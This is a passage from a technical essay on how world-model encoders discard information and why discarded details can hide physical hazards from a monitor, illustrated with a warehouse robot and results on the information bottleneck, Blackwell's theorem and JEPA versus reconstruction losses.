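So far the encoder has been ideal. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that ordinary deep networks approach this ideal on their own. They trained networks on an artificial classification problem and estimated how much information each layer held about the input and the correct label throughout training. They identified a short phase in which the network fitted the labels, then a much longer one in which the layers lost information about the input, and concluded that most of training is compression. A later version of the work, included in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), argues that the layers end up very close to the theoretical bound.

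If this held generally, it would strengthen the argument considerably, because networks would discard irrelevant details even when nobody trained them to. But other researchers soon disputed it. *Information Theoretic Interpretation of Deep learning* (2018) describes experiments in which networks built from ReLU units, a common type whose output has no upper limit, showed no evident compression phase. Saxe and colleagues found that deep linear networks could generalise well without compressing. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun reviewed the evidence in 2023 and called the results inconsistent. They cite one study in which networks that compressed more in the final layer generalised better, and another that found the measured drop in information to be essentially geometric, meaning that points had moved closer together.

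Part of the trouble is how researchers measure mutual information. A standard network is deterministic, and its activations are continuous numbers. Two inputs that differ slightly will usually produce slightly different activations, which in principle are enough to tell the inputs apart. The mutual information between input and layer can then be infinite, as Kolchinsky and colleagues note. To get a finite figure, researchers sort the activations into bins, and the estimate depends on the width of the bins. If training pushes many activations towards the upper limit of a unit's output, they fall into the same bin and the estimate drops, even though the exact values still differ.

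*A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) accepts that mutual information cannot accurately measure compression in deterministic networks, except in limited cases. It reports the view that the two phases result from the binning, but still considers the estimates informative about how a network changes during training. It also describes a proof that two networks can be equivalent in information terms even though one has a clearly better decision rule. Mutual information doesn't measure how easily a later component can use what a layer contains.

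Encoders with continuous activations may not fully merge observations that differ only in a small detail. Whether a floor is shiny, for example, might still change the seventh decimal place of the latent state. Strictly speaking, the encoder would then have kept that detail, and the data processing inequality wouldn't rule out recovering it. In practice, rounding or a little noise would erase the difference, and a predictor might never learn to use it. How much detail is effectively lost depends on how precisely the rest of the system can read the latent state.

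The theory fits better where the limit is explicit, as in the eight-token planner and the noisy latent vector of Freed and colleagues. The latent state in these encoders holds finite information, so the trade-off curve limits how much relevant information they can keep. An ordinary network has no such limit, and Kolchinsky and colleagues point out that the usual training loss for classifiers does not explicitly reward compression. They also show that the layers of a classifier with almost no errors can differ only in how much they compress, since all of them must carry nearly all the information about the label.

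Even with a hard limit, a trained encoder may perform well below the curve, and it may drop different details than an ideal encoder would. The thresholds in the warehouse table also assume that the target is the robot's whole next observation. An encoder trained to predict rewards or another network's latent state has different thresholds, and the floor might not be worth keeping at any β.

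## Why a discarded detail can always turn out to matter

Any difference an encoder discards could in principle matter, whatever its training target. Suppose the encoder maps observations a and b to the same latent state z, both occur from time to time, and the hazard is defined as "a has occurred". A monitor that reads only the latent state receives z in either case, so it will sometimes be wrong.

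In the warehouse, the 3-bit state that keeps the aisle and the floor has eight codes, each covering four observations that differ only in the sign and the lamp. Suppose the hazard is one particular observation, with the obstacle in the first aisle, a matt floor, an open sign and the lamp on. Seven of the codes rule it out, and the eighth leaves a one-in-four chance. The latent state removes about half of the 0.20 bits of uncertainty about this hazard. A cautious robot could always avoid the hazard by stopping whenever it gets the eighth code, but it would make three needless stops for every necessary one.

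### Hazards that leave no trace

A stronger theorem concerns hazards about which the latent state carries no information. Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020) call it "No Free Generalization" in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*. If a latent state Z keeps less than all the information in a discrete observation X, there is always a label Y with I(Y;X) > 0 but I(Y;Z) = 0. They conclude that compressing a representation safely requires assuming something about the task.

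The label Y is chosen to be independent of Z and, together with Z, to determine the observation X. Y supplies whatever Z left out, so it should carry at least H(X) − I(X;Z) bits about the observation. For the aisle-and-floor state, the sign and the lamp together form such a label, which carries 5 − 3 = 2 bits. "The sign is closed" is one hazard that this state can't help predict, because the odds are even whichever code the monitor reads.

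Here the label is a function of the observation alone because every code covers four equally likely observations, but in general it need not be. The construction relies on a lemma by Achille and Soatto, in which the missing variable is a random number between 0 and 1.

A hazard may have to be partly random for the latent state to carry no information about it. Suppose an encoder has two codes, one covering three equally likely observations and the other covering two. The latent state carries no information about the hazard only if the hazard is equally probable under both codes. If the hazard is a fixed set of observations, its probability is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 under the first code and 0, 1/2 or 1 under the second, so the two match only for a hazard that never happens or always does. But suppose the hazard is partly random. Under the first code, an accident always follows one observation, follows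 another half the time and never follows the third. Under the second code, it always follows one observation and never the other. The probability of an accident is then 1/2 under both codes, so the latent state doesn't help predict it.

This only slightly weakens the theorem as a claim about accidents, because most accidents involve chance. A shiny floor, for example, makes a skid more likely but not certain.

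### When the encoder itself is noisy

Randomness in the encoder is a more serious problem. Federici and colleagues allow for it, but their proof assumes that once the observation is known, the latent state gives no further information about the label. Their construction can break this assumption.

Suppose the observation is only the floor patch, and the latent state is a copy of it that is wrong one time in ten. The copy keeps 0.53 of the 1 bit, so the theorem should apply. The construction produces the label "the copy is wrong". This label is independent of the latent state, and the two together determine the floor patch. But the label describes the encoder's noise, and it is also independent of the floor patch.

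No other label works. If an accident has probability p on a shiny floor and q on a matt one, a monitor should expect it with probability 0.9p + 0.1q after reading "shiny" and 0.1p + 0.9q after reading "matt". These are equal only if p equals q, which would mean the floor doesn't affect the probability of an accident. *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy* (2015) proves the same result for any two dependent variables with two values each. The theorem, as stated, is therefore false for some noisy encoders.

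The exact condition comes from privacy research on how to release useful data that reveals nothing about a private variable. The mathematics is the same if the private variable is the latent state and the released data is the hazard label. *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation* (Rassouli and Gündüz, 2017) starts by listing, for each observation, the probabilities that it produces each value of the latent state (each code). A hidden label exists exactly when these lists are linearly dependent, meaning that two different mixtures of observations produce the codes with the same frequencies. In one of the paper's examples, the latent state is noisy and has two values, while the observation has four values and 1.75 bits of entropy. A label can carry 0.91 of those bits while the latent state reveals nothing about it.

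*Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints* (2015) points out that the condition always holds when there are more possible observations than codes. It credits Toby Berger and Raymond Yeung with showing that a yes-or-no label is enough in that case. So the theorem holds for an encoder like the eight-token planner's, noisy or not, because it has far fewer codes than there are possible images.

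A latent state that is a single noisy number can keep some trace of every label that depends only on the observation. Rassouli and Gündüz prove this for the case where the latent state and the observation are correlated Gaussian variables. But the trace may be too faint to use. For example, a copy of the floor patch that is wrong 45% of the time keeps only 0.007 bits. If a Gaussian encoder leaves out a whole component, as the ideal one does below that component's threshold, a hazard that depends only on that component leaves no trace.

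### Garbled signals and worse decisions

A robot needs information to act, so we can also ask whether losing a detail makes its decisions worse. David Blackwell answered this question in the early 1950s. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2013) defines a decision problem by the possible states of the world and their probabilities, the available actions, and the reward for each action in each state. A garbling of a signal is anything we can produce from the signal, possibly with added randomness, without looking at the world again. A latent state is therefore a garbling of the observation.

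Blackwell's theorem, as *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) sets it out, is that two conditions are equivalent:

1. In every decision problem, someone who sees signal P and uses it optimally can expect at least as high a reward as someone who sees signal Q.
2. Q is a garbling of P.

The second condition implies the first, because anyone who has P can garble it and then act as if they had only Q. The converse is much harder to prove, and it matters more for compression. If garbling the latent state cannot reproduce the observation's information about the world, then there is some decision problem in which an agent who sees the observation can do strictly better than one who sees only the latent state.

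In the door sign example, suppose the robot gains a point for driving through an open door, loses a point for hitting a closed one and gets nothing for waiting. If it can read the sign, it drives when the sign shows "open" and waits otherwise. It then earns an average of 0.8 points each time it drives and 0.4 overall. If it knows only the aisle and the floor, the door is equally likely to be open or closed, so its average is zero whether it drives or waits.

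Some garblings can be undone, depending on what determines the rewards. If the rewards depend only on future observations, the 4-bit state without the lamp is as good as the full observation. The robot can toss a coin to guess whether the lamp is on, and the completed observation has the same statistical relation to the future as the real one. The coin toss doesn't help if the reward depends on whether the lamp is on now.

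Blackwell proved that an AI with a garbled picture of the world will decide less than optimally for at least one goal, but not for every goal. A robot that only has to avoid the obstacle does as well with the 2-bit aisle state as with all 5 bits. Accounts of the theorem sometimes overstate it. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) claims that such an AI will decide less than optimally whatever its goal.

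Bertschinger and Rauh also prove that two signals are equivalent if each does as well as the other in every problem with only two actions. So if a latent state has lost anything that any decision needs, it will do worse than the observation in some choice between two actions, such as stopping or going. Another of their results is that making a state of the world a thousand times more common has the same effect on the best decision as multiplying its rewards and penalties by a thousand. Therefore, if a latent state is as good as the observation for every possible reward at the training frequencies, it stays as good at any other frequencies, provided that every state had some chance of occurring in training and the sensor still works the same way.

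*The Variational Deficiency Bottleneck* (Banerjee and Montúfar, 2018) shows that if the latent state comes from the observation, the information it has lost about a target is "unique information" that only the observation carries. If any is lost, at least one decision about the target can be made better with the observation than with the latent state. The four-state model that lost only 0.5% of its predictive information is therefore still worse for at least one decision.

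*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) notes that Blackwell's comparison gives an order but doesn't measure how much worse one predictor is than another. The paper defines such a measure using only decision problems with bounded rewards. Some bound is necessary because increasing the rewards can make any gap arbitrarily large. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) is less demanding and compares losses only over a fixed set of decisions.

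### More bits can mean worse decisions

Choosing the encoder that keeps the most information about the world may not reduce the danger. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the signal with more information leads to worse decisions. The example is abstract, but it translates easily to the warehouse.

The robot can be in one of three situations: no parcel is waiting (probability 3/8), a parcel is waiting and the path is clear (3/8), or a parcel is waiting and a person is in the way (1/4). When a parcel is waiting, the robot earns a point for driving if the path is clear and a point for braking if a person is in the way. With no parcel, it earns nothing either way. It can have only one of two sensors, A or B, each of which reads 0 half the time and 1 half the time.

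| Reading | No parcel | Path clear | Person in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor A reads 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Sensor A reads 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Sensor B reads 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Sensor B reads 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With sensor A, the robot should drive when the sensor reads 0 and brake when it reads 1, which earns half a point on average. With sensor B, driving on a 0 earns a quarter of a point and either action on a 1 earns half a point, so the average is only 3/8. Yet B carries 0.66 bits of information about the situation, while A carries only 0.31. Rauh and colleagues prove that B carries at least as much information as A no matter how common each of the three situations is.

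Both sensors carry 0.31 bits about whether a person is in the way. Sensor B's other 0.34 bits help to identify the times when no parcel is waiting, but the robot's choice makes no difference at those times. When B reads 1, the robot has no reason to prefer braking to driving, whereas a 1 from sensor A favours braking by two to one.

The relation between A and B is called coarse-graining. Suppose that, whenever nobody is in the way, a coin toss decides whether sensor B is shown an empty counter or a waiting parcel with a clear path. B's readings would then have the same relation to the true situation as A's. Blurring the world before B measures it destroys information but improves the robot's decisions. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which concerns changes made to a reading after the sensor produces it, because neither sensor's reading is a garbling of the other's.

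Replacing an encoder with one that keeps more bits therefore may not improve the robot's decisions. Adding components to the latent state while keeping all the old ones is safer. The old state can then be recovered from the new one, so the best available decision can't get worse, although a real predictor may still use the added information poorly.

### Counting the hazards

A compressed state always misses some hazard. To count how many it misses, we can treat each hazard as the set of observations that lead to harm. Each of the 32 warehouse observations is either in the set or not, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible hazards. A latent state can express a hazard exactly when no code covers both a harmful and a harmless observation, so a state with k codes can express 2ᵏ hazards.

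| Latent state | Codes | Hazards it can express | Share of all hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full observation | 32 | 2³² | all |
| Two observations merged | 31 | 2³¹ | half |
| All but the lamp (4 bits) | 16 | 65,536 | 15 in a million |
| Aisle and floor (3 bits) | 8 | 256 | 6 in 100 million |
| Aisle only (2 bits) | 4 | 16 | 4 in a billion |

These numbers are a poor measure of danger. The 4-bit state misses more than 99.99% of the hazards, yet it loses nothing about the robot's future observations. The count also depends only on the number of codes. A 3-bit state that keeps the floor, the sign and the lamp but drops the obstacle can express 256 hazards too, although the robot would keep running into things. Kim argues that the usefulness of a latent state depends on how well its discards fit the task, and the count doesn't measure that fit.

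A state that cannot express a hazard exactly can still give some warning of it. If we pick a hazard at random from the 4.3 billion, a monitor with the list of harmful observations and the 4-bit state will correctly classify an observation as harmful or harmless 75% of the time on average, compared with about 57% if it had no information about the observation.

The main problem is that almost all of these hazards are unlike real ones. A typical set contains about 16 observations with no pattern. The robot might crash in the first aisle if the floor is matt, the sign open and the lamp on, but not if the lamp is off, and the reverse might be true in the second aisle. For any two observations, exactly half of all the sets contain just one of them. This holds whether the two differ only in the lamp or in everything, so the count gives no reason to think one difference matters more than another.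 Satosi Watanabe made a similar point in the 1960s with the "theorem of the ugly duckling", according to which any two things have as many properties in common as any other two if every possible property counts equally.

The shares are thousands of times higher than those in the table, though still low, if we count only simple hazards, which require particular values for one or more of the four parts, such as "shiny floor and closed sign". Of the 134 simple hazards, the 4-bit state can express 44 (33%) and the aisle-and-floor state can express 14 (10%).

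### Does existence amount to a warning?

A similar debate has gone on for decades about the no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate these theorems with someone predicting whether each morning's oatmeal will be tasty. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in another three, and three errors in the last. If all eight histories are equally likely, no rule is better than guessing.

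David Wolpert, who proved general versions of this result in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that giving every history the same probability amounts to assuming that nothing can be learned from the past. They think a weaker claim holds without that assumption, namely that any algorithm that learns from data alone does badly in some situation where another does well.

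The same distinction applies to compression. The figure of 15 in a million is a probability only if every set of observations is equally likely to be the hazard, and nobody has a reason to believe that. We can show without this assumption that some hazard exists that the latent state can't express, but we can't estimate the risk without assuming something about how likely each hazard is.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, add evidence that real problems are far from random. Nearly all randomly labelled datasets can't be compressed much, but the team used trained networks to compress the labels of most of the real datasets they tried by a large factor. Networks designed for images also generalised well on tables of airline delays and advertising clicks that the team had rearranged into pictures. They argue that learning algorithms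 succeed because they are biased towards simple patterns, and real data mostly follows such patterns.

This is a good answer to the no-free-lunch theorems, but it is less reassuring about encoders. A learning algorithm biased toward simplicity fails mostly on complicated problems that rarely come up. But an encoder can fail because of a hazard as simple as a shiny floor, since the aisle-only state carries no information about whether the floor is shiny.

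The theorem also matters in practice because engineers may use a latent state for a new purpose. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that must predict whether a drawer will open. Its latent state can leave out the drawer's texture but must track whether there might be a latch. According to the same paper, a state good enough to rank one policy's actions may not be good enough to estimate forces. If engineers later have the robot pull harder on the drawer, it may need information that the original task didn't require its encoder to keep.

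However, the existence argument applies to far more than world models. A camera also produces the same image for some scenes that differ, so some hazards are undetectable from its raw images. Human eyesight has the same limit. Rejecting every system with a possible blind spot would therefore leave no system to use.

A missing detail needn't lead to an accident either. An owner who knows that some floors are shiny can have the robot drive slowly on all of them, even if it can't tell which ones are shiny. The robot loses time but stays safe. This works only for hazards that someone has foreseen.

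Wolpert argued that anyone who uses a learning algorithm must show that the world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this because Wolpert never justified the assumption that all situations are equally likely. Where people could get hurt, it seems reasonable to ask the designer for some evidence that discarding the details is harmless, and this request doesn't depend on that assumption. But it would be unreasonable to ask for proof that no possible hazard depends on those details, since the theorem shows that no compressed state could meet that standard.

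The risk also grows with the number of robots. Suppose a company installs robots with the same encoder in 200 warehouses, and each warehouse has an independent 1% chance of containing a real hazard that depends on a dropped detail. The chance that at least one warehouse contains such a hazard is 87%. If the chance per warehouse were one in a million, the total would be 0.02%. The theorem is consistent with both figures, so the company can't use it to judge the risk without knowing which details the encoder drops and how often accidents depend on them.

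## How the training objective decides what is kept

An encoder's loss, the number that training minimizes, largely determines which details the encoder drops. Two encoders with the same architecture and data can keep different details if their losses differ. Most world models use one of four kinds of loss, or a mixture of them.

### Four kinds of loss

In the formulas below, x is an observation, z its latent state, a an action and t the time step.

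A reconstruction loss requires a decoder, which tries to redraw the observation from the latent state. The loss is the squared error of the copy:

‖x − decoder(z)‖²

Training a model to reconstruct images encourages it to keep details that change many pixels, or a few pixels by a lot, whether or not those details matter for anything else. Dreamer, the family of models that includes DreamerV3, is the usual example. *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) describes Dreamer as learning how latent states follow one another and how probable each image is given its latent state. Dreamer also trains on rewards, so its full loss combines reconstruction with other terms.

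In a JEPA, the predictor forecasts the next latent state, and the loss compares this forecast with what the encoder produces one step later:

‖predictor(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ R(z)

An encoder could bring the first term to zero by giving every observation the same latent state. R prevents this collapse by penalising latent states that bunch together. In *LeWorldModel*, R has a weight λ of 0.1 and pushes the latent states towards a bell curve in every direction. The encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target, so it can reduce the prediction error by leaving out whatever the predictor gets wrong. The loss therefore rewards keeping predictable details, including backgrounds that barely change between frames.

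V-JEPA 2 applies the same idea to video by predicting the latent states of hidden regions. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that its developers trained it on over a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of unlabelled robot video to turn it into a model that plans for robot arms. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) acknowledges that the planning model's abilities depend fundamentally on what the original encoder captured.

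MuZero predicts rewards, the long-term value of a position and which move to make. In simplified form, its loss is

(reward error)² + (value error)² + move error

and it rewards keeping only what affects these predictions. Bisimulation also relies on rewards, but it compares pairs of situations. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Invariant Visual Representations for Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models*, give the distance between two situations as

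d(s, s′) = |r(s) − r(s′)| + γ W(s, s′)

Here r is the expected reward, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. W is the distance between the two distributions over next situations, measured with d itself. Training adjusts the encoder until distances between latent states match d.

If two warehouse situations differ only in the floor patch, the robot earns the same rewards in both at walking pace. The difference in the floor persists, so the equation for the distance between them becomes d = γd. The only solution is d = 0, so the encoder should merge the two situations however different they look. If the robot lost one point at every step on a shiny floor and γ were 0.9, the equation would be d = 1 + 0.9d, and the distance would be 10.

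The fourth kind of loss concerns controllability. An inverse dynamics model receives two successive latent states and guesses which action came between them:

−log p(aₜ | zₜ, zₜ₊₁)

This rewards keeping anything that the agent's actions change, such as its own position, because the change gives the action away.

The table shows what information about the warehouse an ideal encoder would keep under each loss. The robot is rewarded for getting through an open door at walking pace without hitting the obstacle, and it cannot move or switch any of the four things.

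| Loss | Obstacle | Floor patch | Door sign | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, with enough room | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Latent prediction | kept | kept | kept if room remains | dropped |
| Reward or value | kept | dropped | kept | dropped |
| Inverse dynamics | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped |

A robot that skids on shiny floors would therefore do better with latent prediction than with a reward loss that doesn't account for skidding, but latent prediction wouldn't help if the danger depended on the lamp.

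### LeCun's case for dropping what is hard to predict

Yann LeCun, who proposed the JEPA design while chief AI scientist at Meta, wants encoders to drop unpredictable detail. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) argues that a model required to predict every pixel devotes capacity to unpredictable and irrelevant details, such as the exact positions of roadside leaves.

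Dropping detail also allows longer forecasts. If someone is making crêpes, we can predict that they will fetch flour, milk and eggs, mix them and fry the batter, but nobody could predict the path of their hands, millisecond by millisecond, for more than a moment. In a set of slides, LeCun (2025) compares this with physics, where scientists look for a few variables that make prediction possible, and describes the result as a representation from which "irrelevant and unpredictable information is eliminated".

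A detail can be unpredictable and still be relevant. Unlike the leaves, a traffic light that is about to change matters even though it is hard to predict. In *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*, the robotics researcher animajumdar (2026) considers the main unresolved technical question about JEPAs to be whether the features they can predict are also the useful ones. A feature that never varies, for example, is perfectly predictable but gives a robot no information. The researcher is still fairly optimistic, citing DINO, an image encoder trained in a similar way whose features work well for many vision tasks, and bets that JEPAs will be a critical part of robotics within about five years.

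LeCun's 2022 proposal had more protection against this problem than many later models. It specified latent states that are as informative as possible about their inputs, and it gave the predictor an extra variable to represent what it could not predict. It also had a built-in cost for harms such as damage to the agent, which could help train the other parts. LeWorldModel has no such costs or extra variable. Its developers train it without rewards so that it will suit many tasks.

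Its latent state still retains a lot. In a task where an agent pushes a block, a small nonlinear probe estimated the block's position and angle from the 192 numbers of the latent state, with correlations to the true values of 0.999 and 0.990. In a more complex task with a robot arm and a cube, images decoded from the predicted latent states showed the overall scene but lost finer details such as the angle of the gripper. The researchers also altered recorded scenes in three environments. Abruptly moving an object to a random place raised the prediction error significantly in all three, while changing an object's colour had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Giving position priority over colour is sensible for pushing blocks, but would be a poor choice in a task where colour served as a warning.

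### When latent prediction beats reconstruction

In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) worked out when joint-embedding and reconstruction models remove irrelevant detail. The models they studied are linear, and the inputs have some important components and some that contain only noise. During training, random alterations called augmentations produce different versions of each input. A reconstruction model has to restore the original from an altered version. A joint-embedding model, the broader type to which JEPAs belong, has to give two altered versions similar latent states. A model succeeds if it keeps the important components and drops the noise.

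The team proved that, even with unlimited data, success requires augmentations that disturb the noise components enough. Let α² be the variance of this disturbance, as a multiple of the noise's own variance. In the simple case where the important components have variance 1, the noise components have variance v and the augmentations disturb nothing but the noise, the team's formulas reduce to:

- reconstruction succeeds if α² > v − 1
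- joint embedding succeeds if α² > 0

If the noise has variance 4, reconstruction needs disturbances with more than three times that variance, while joint embedding succeeds with any disturbance at all. If the noise has variance 0.5, reconstruction needs no disturbance, because it keeps the components with the most variance and here those are the important ones. Joint embedding keeps the components that stay the same between versions, so it still needs some disturbance to identify them.

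Latent prediction is generally safer when irrelevant variation is strong, and reconstruction is safer when it is weak. The team found a matching pattern in deep networks tested on corrupted photographs. Between the mildest and the most severe corruption, accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% for a reconstruction model and by 10.5% and 12.4% for two joint-embedding models. Huang likewise reports that JEPA-style models filtered out the noise in a toy system with a noisy distractor, while reconstruction models did not.

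This is good support for LeCun's position, but the theorem assumes that the irrelevant components have already been identified. In a world model that predicts the next frame, the passage of time acts as an augmentation. Anything that changes unpredictably between frames then looks like noise, even if somebody's safety depends on it. Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help. Van Assel and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a model trained on correct labels can overcome badly chosen augmentations, but that neither of the two label-free methods can.

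### A bit that decides the reward but predicts nothing

Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, directly tested what happens to a detail that is relevant but unpredictable. The experiment classifies features by whether the agent's actions change them and whether they affect the reward. In driving, the four combinations might look like this:

| | Affects the reward | Doesn't affect the reward |
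|---|---|---|
| Agent can change it | the car's speed | the radio's volume |
| Agent can't change it | a traffic light | leaves by the road |

The main test world models the traffic light case. Each observation is a 12 by 12 pixel greyscale image. A 3 by 3 patch in one corner shows a single bit, and the rest is a wave pattern that advances completely predictably. The agent earns a reward when its action matches the bit.

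One setting controls how likely the bit is to keep its value at the next step. At 1.0 the bit never changes, and at 0.5, the value used for the main results, it is equally likely to change or stay the same. The bit determines the reward equally at every setting, so Pendharkar could vary how predictable the bit is without changing how relevant it is to the reward.

Pendharkar trained the same encoder, with a latent state of 128 numbers, on six losses, using three random seeds for each loss. Pendharkar then used a linear probe to predict the bit from the latent state. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. The table shows the probe's average accuracy in the main world and in a second world with a drifting texture and a marker for the agent.

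| Loss | Main world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| JEPA, predictor given the action | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| JEPA with a controllability term | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Inverse dynamics, random actions | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| JEPA with reward prediction | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The figures of 0.61 and 0.60 varied a lot between seeds. A separate estimate of mutual information agreed with the main-world results, giving about zero bits for the four reward-free predictive losses and one full bit for the other two. The encoders that lost the bit had not collapsed, since their latent states still effectively used about 40 dimensions.

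A larger latent state did not preserve the bit. When Pendharkar widened it from 16 to 1,024 numbers, plain JEPA's accuracy rose only from 0.51 to 0.56. A small number of reward labels did help. Accuracy was 0.72 with labels on 1% of transitions. It was 0.77 with 2%, just above Pendharkar's threshold of 0.75 for counting the bit as retained, and 1.00 with 5%.

Inverse dynamics also kept the bit when the training actions came from a policy that usually chose correctly. Those actions depended on the bit, so the encoder could use it to predict them. A robot that learns from skilled human drivers might benefit in the same way, because their braking depends on what they see.

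Kim states as a general proposition that a latent state can preserve what is needed to predict future observations and still lose distinctions that affect rewards. The bit in this experiment is in effect the warehouse lamp, except that reward depends on it, and the causal states would leave it out too. The experiment adds evidence that real networks drop such a bit even when they have spare capacity and the bit is easy to detect.

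It is less clear how much this matters outside the experiment. The worlds are tiny, and Pendharkar stresses that the study shows only that the failure exists, not how often it occurs or whether V-JEPA 2 has it. Redrawing the bit at every step is also extreme, since most warning signs last longer than one frame. In a check on a third test world where the bit never changed, JEPA retained it perfectly. The main world also never shows the agent what a wrong action does, whereas a real driver who ignores a red light may see another car coming.

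Unpredictability can't be the only reason these small networks lost details. In the main world, plain JEPA also lost the features that the agent could change, with accuracies of about 0.51. So did the version whose predictor received the action, even though the action makes the next values of these features predictable.

### Why more room may not help

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that a JEPA doesn't have to lose anything. LeJEPA is a type of JEPA that pushes its latent states towards a bell curve, as LeWorldModel does. Suppose the world has N independent variables that follow bell curves, each has the same correlation ρ with its next value, and the latent state has N dimensions. The best encoder then recovers every variable, apart from a possible rotation or reflection of the whole set.

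The proof depends on how well different functions of a variable predict their own next values. A linear copy of the variable has correlation ρ with its next value. In a nonlinear function, the quadratic part has correlation ρ², the cubic part ρ³, and so on. Since ρ is below 1, any nonlinearity makes the latent state less predictable, so the encoder does best with linear copies.

The same mathematics suggests that when variables differ in predictability, an encoder can use its spare room for a second version of a variable it already has instead of a less predictable one, unless the rest of the loss discourages it. If one variable has a correlation of 0.99 and another has 0.97, the quadratic part of the first has a correlation of 0.98, which is higher than that of a straight copy of the second. In Pendharkar's main world, the wave pattern is fully predictable, so every function of it is too.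 There may be enough such functions to fill a latent state of any practical width before the random bit is encoded.

Klindt and colleagues also trained an encoder on recordings of a simulated arm with two joints. The joint angles had correlations of 1.000 and 0.999 with their values in the next frame, and the latent state explained 71% of the variation in the first angle and none in the second. When the researchers used frames eight steps apart, the correlations were 0.992 and 0.982, and the latent state explained 80% and 78% of the variation. These recordings broke several of the theorem's assumptions, so the small difference in predictability may not be the whole cause. But the choice of time step affected whether the encoder kept the second angle, which matters for controlling the arm.

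When the latent state had fewer dimensions than the world had variables, it represented some variables well and the rest poorly, rather than losing a little accuracy on all of them. Klindt and colleagues leave open which variables it represents well.

### Choosing features as a set

Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) reply to Pendharkar in *Predictive Closure*, arguing that it is a mistake to judge each feature by its own predictability. A traffic light's next colour may be impossible to predict, but its present colour helps to predict whether a waiting cyclist will move. If the latent state includes the cyclist, dropping the light makes the cyclist harder to predict.

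Their criterion applies to whole sets of features. Among all the sets that exactly fill the latent state, an ideally trained JEPA keeps the set S that maximises

I(Sₜ; Sₜ₊₁)

This is the mutual information between the present values of the set and its own next values. The proof has three steps.

1. The term that prevents collapse fixes the distribution of latent states, and therefore their entropy.
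2. With the entropy fixed, the mutual information between successive latent states is higher the less uncertainty remains about the next one.
3. If prediction errors follow a bell curve with equal spread in every direction, less uncertainty is the same as a smaller squared error.

Without the assumption about errors, training maximises only a lower bound on the mutual information.

In the warehouse, the rewired lamp is on exactly when a forklift will move at the next step. A latent state with room for 2 bits can hold either the lamp's state and whether the forklift is moving now, or door signs.

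| What the latent state holds | Bits shared with its own next values |
|---|---|
| Lamp and forklift | 1.00 |
| Lamp and one door sign | 0.53 |
| Two door signs that flip one time in ten | 1.06 |
| Two door signs that flip one time in five | 0.56 |

The lamp's current value doesn't help predict its next value, and the same is true of the forklift, so a method that ranked features one by one would put both last. Together they share a full bit of information with the next step, which is more than the pair of signs that flip one time in five. The steadier pair of signs shares slightly more than a bit, so it ranks above the lamp and forklift even though nothing about those two has changed.

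Levy and colleagues divide the uncertainty that remains about a set's next values into two parts. The first is uncertainty that even the full observation could not remove. The second, which they call predictive leakage, is uncertainty that the full observation could remove but the chosen features can't. Keeping the lamp adds one bit of the first kind, because its next value is random. If the latent state holds the forklift, dropping the lamp adds one bit of leakage. Keeping Pendharkar's bit also adds uncertainty of the first kind, but dropping it adds no leakage, because it doesn't help predict anything else. By this criterion, too, a JEPA should drop it.

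### Testing the criterion

The researchers tested these predictions on collages of small photographs. They limited the latent state to three numbers so that it could not hold everything, and trained most models three times.

In the traffic light test, each collage had two photographs and a light that turned red or green with equal probability at each step. One of the photographs was also replaced at each step, and the experimenters varied how often the light's colour determined which one, from never to always. At both extremes, each photograph had a 50% chance of staying. The more often the light determined the replacement, the more accurately a probe could read its colour from the latent state. When the light always determined the replacement, the model could also distinguish the true next collage from an impossible one 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

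Another test used two pairs of photographs, A with B and C with D. At each step, a photograph could move to its partner's position. For A and B, the chance of this stayed at 100% in one direction and 60% in the other. For C and D, the chance was 90% in one direction, and the researchers raised it from 60% to 100% in the other. In all three runs, the latent state switched from favouring A and B to favouring C and D, although nothing about A and B had changed. Levy and colleagues note that if an engineer adds sensors for an unrelated but very predictable process, the encoder may drop information it used to keep.

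A highly predictable group can also be too big to fit. The team enlarged the competing group from 2 photographs to 16 while keeping its average chance of copying at 93%, compared with 85% for A and B. With 16 photographs in the competing group, A and B were better represented in all three runs, despite being less predictable. With a weaker penalty against collapse, this reversal occurred in only one of three runs.

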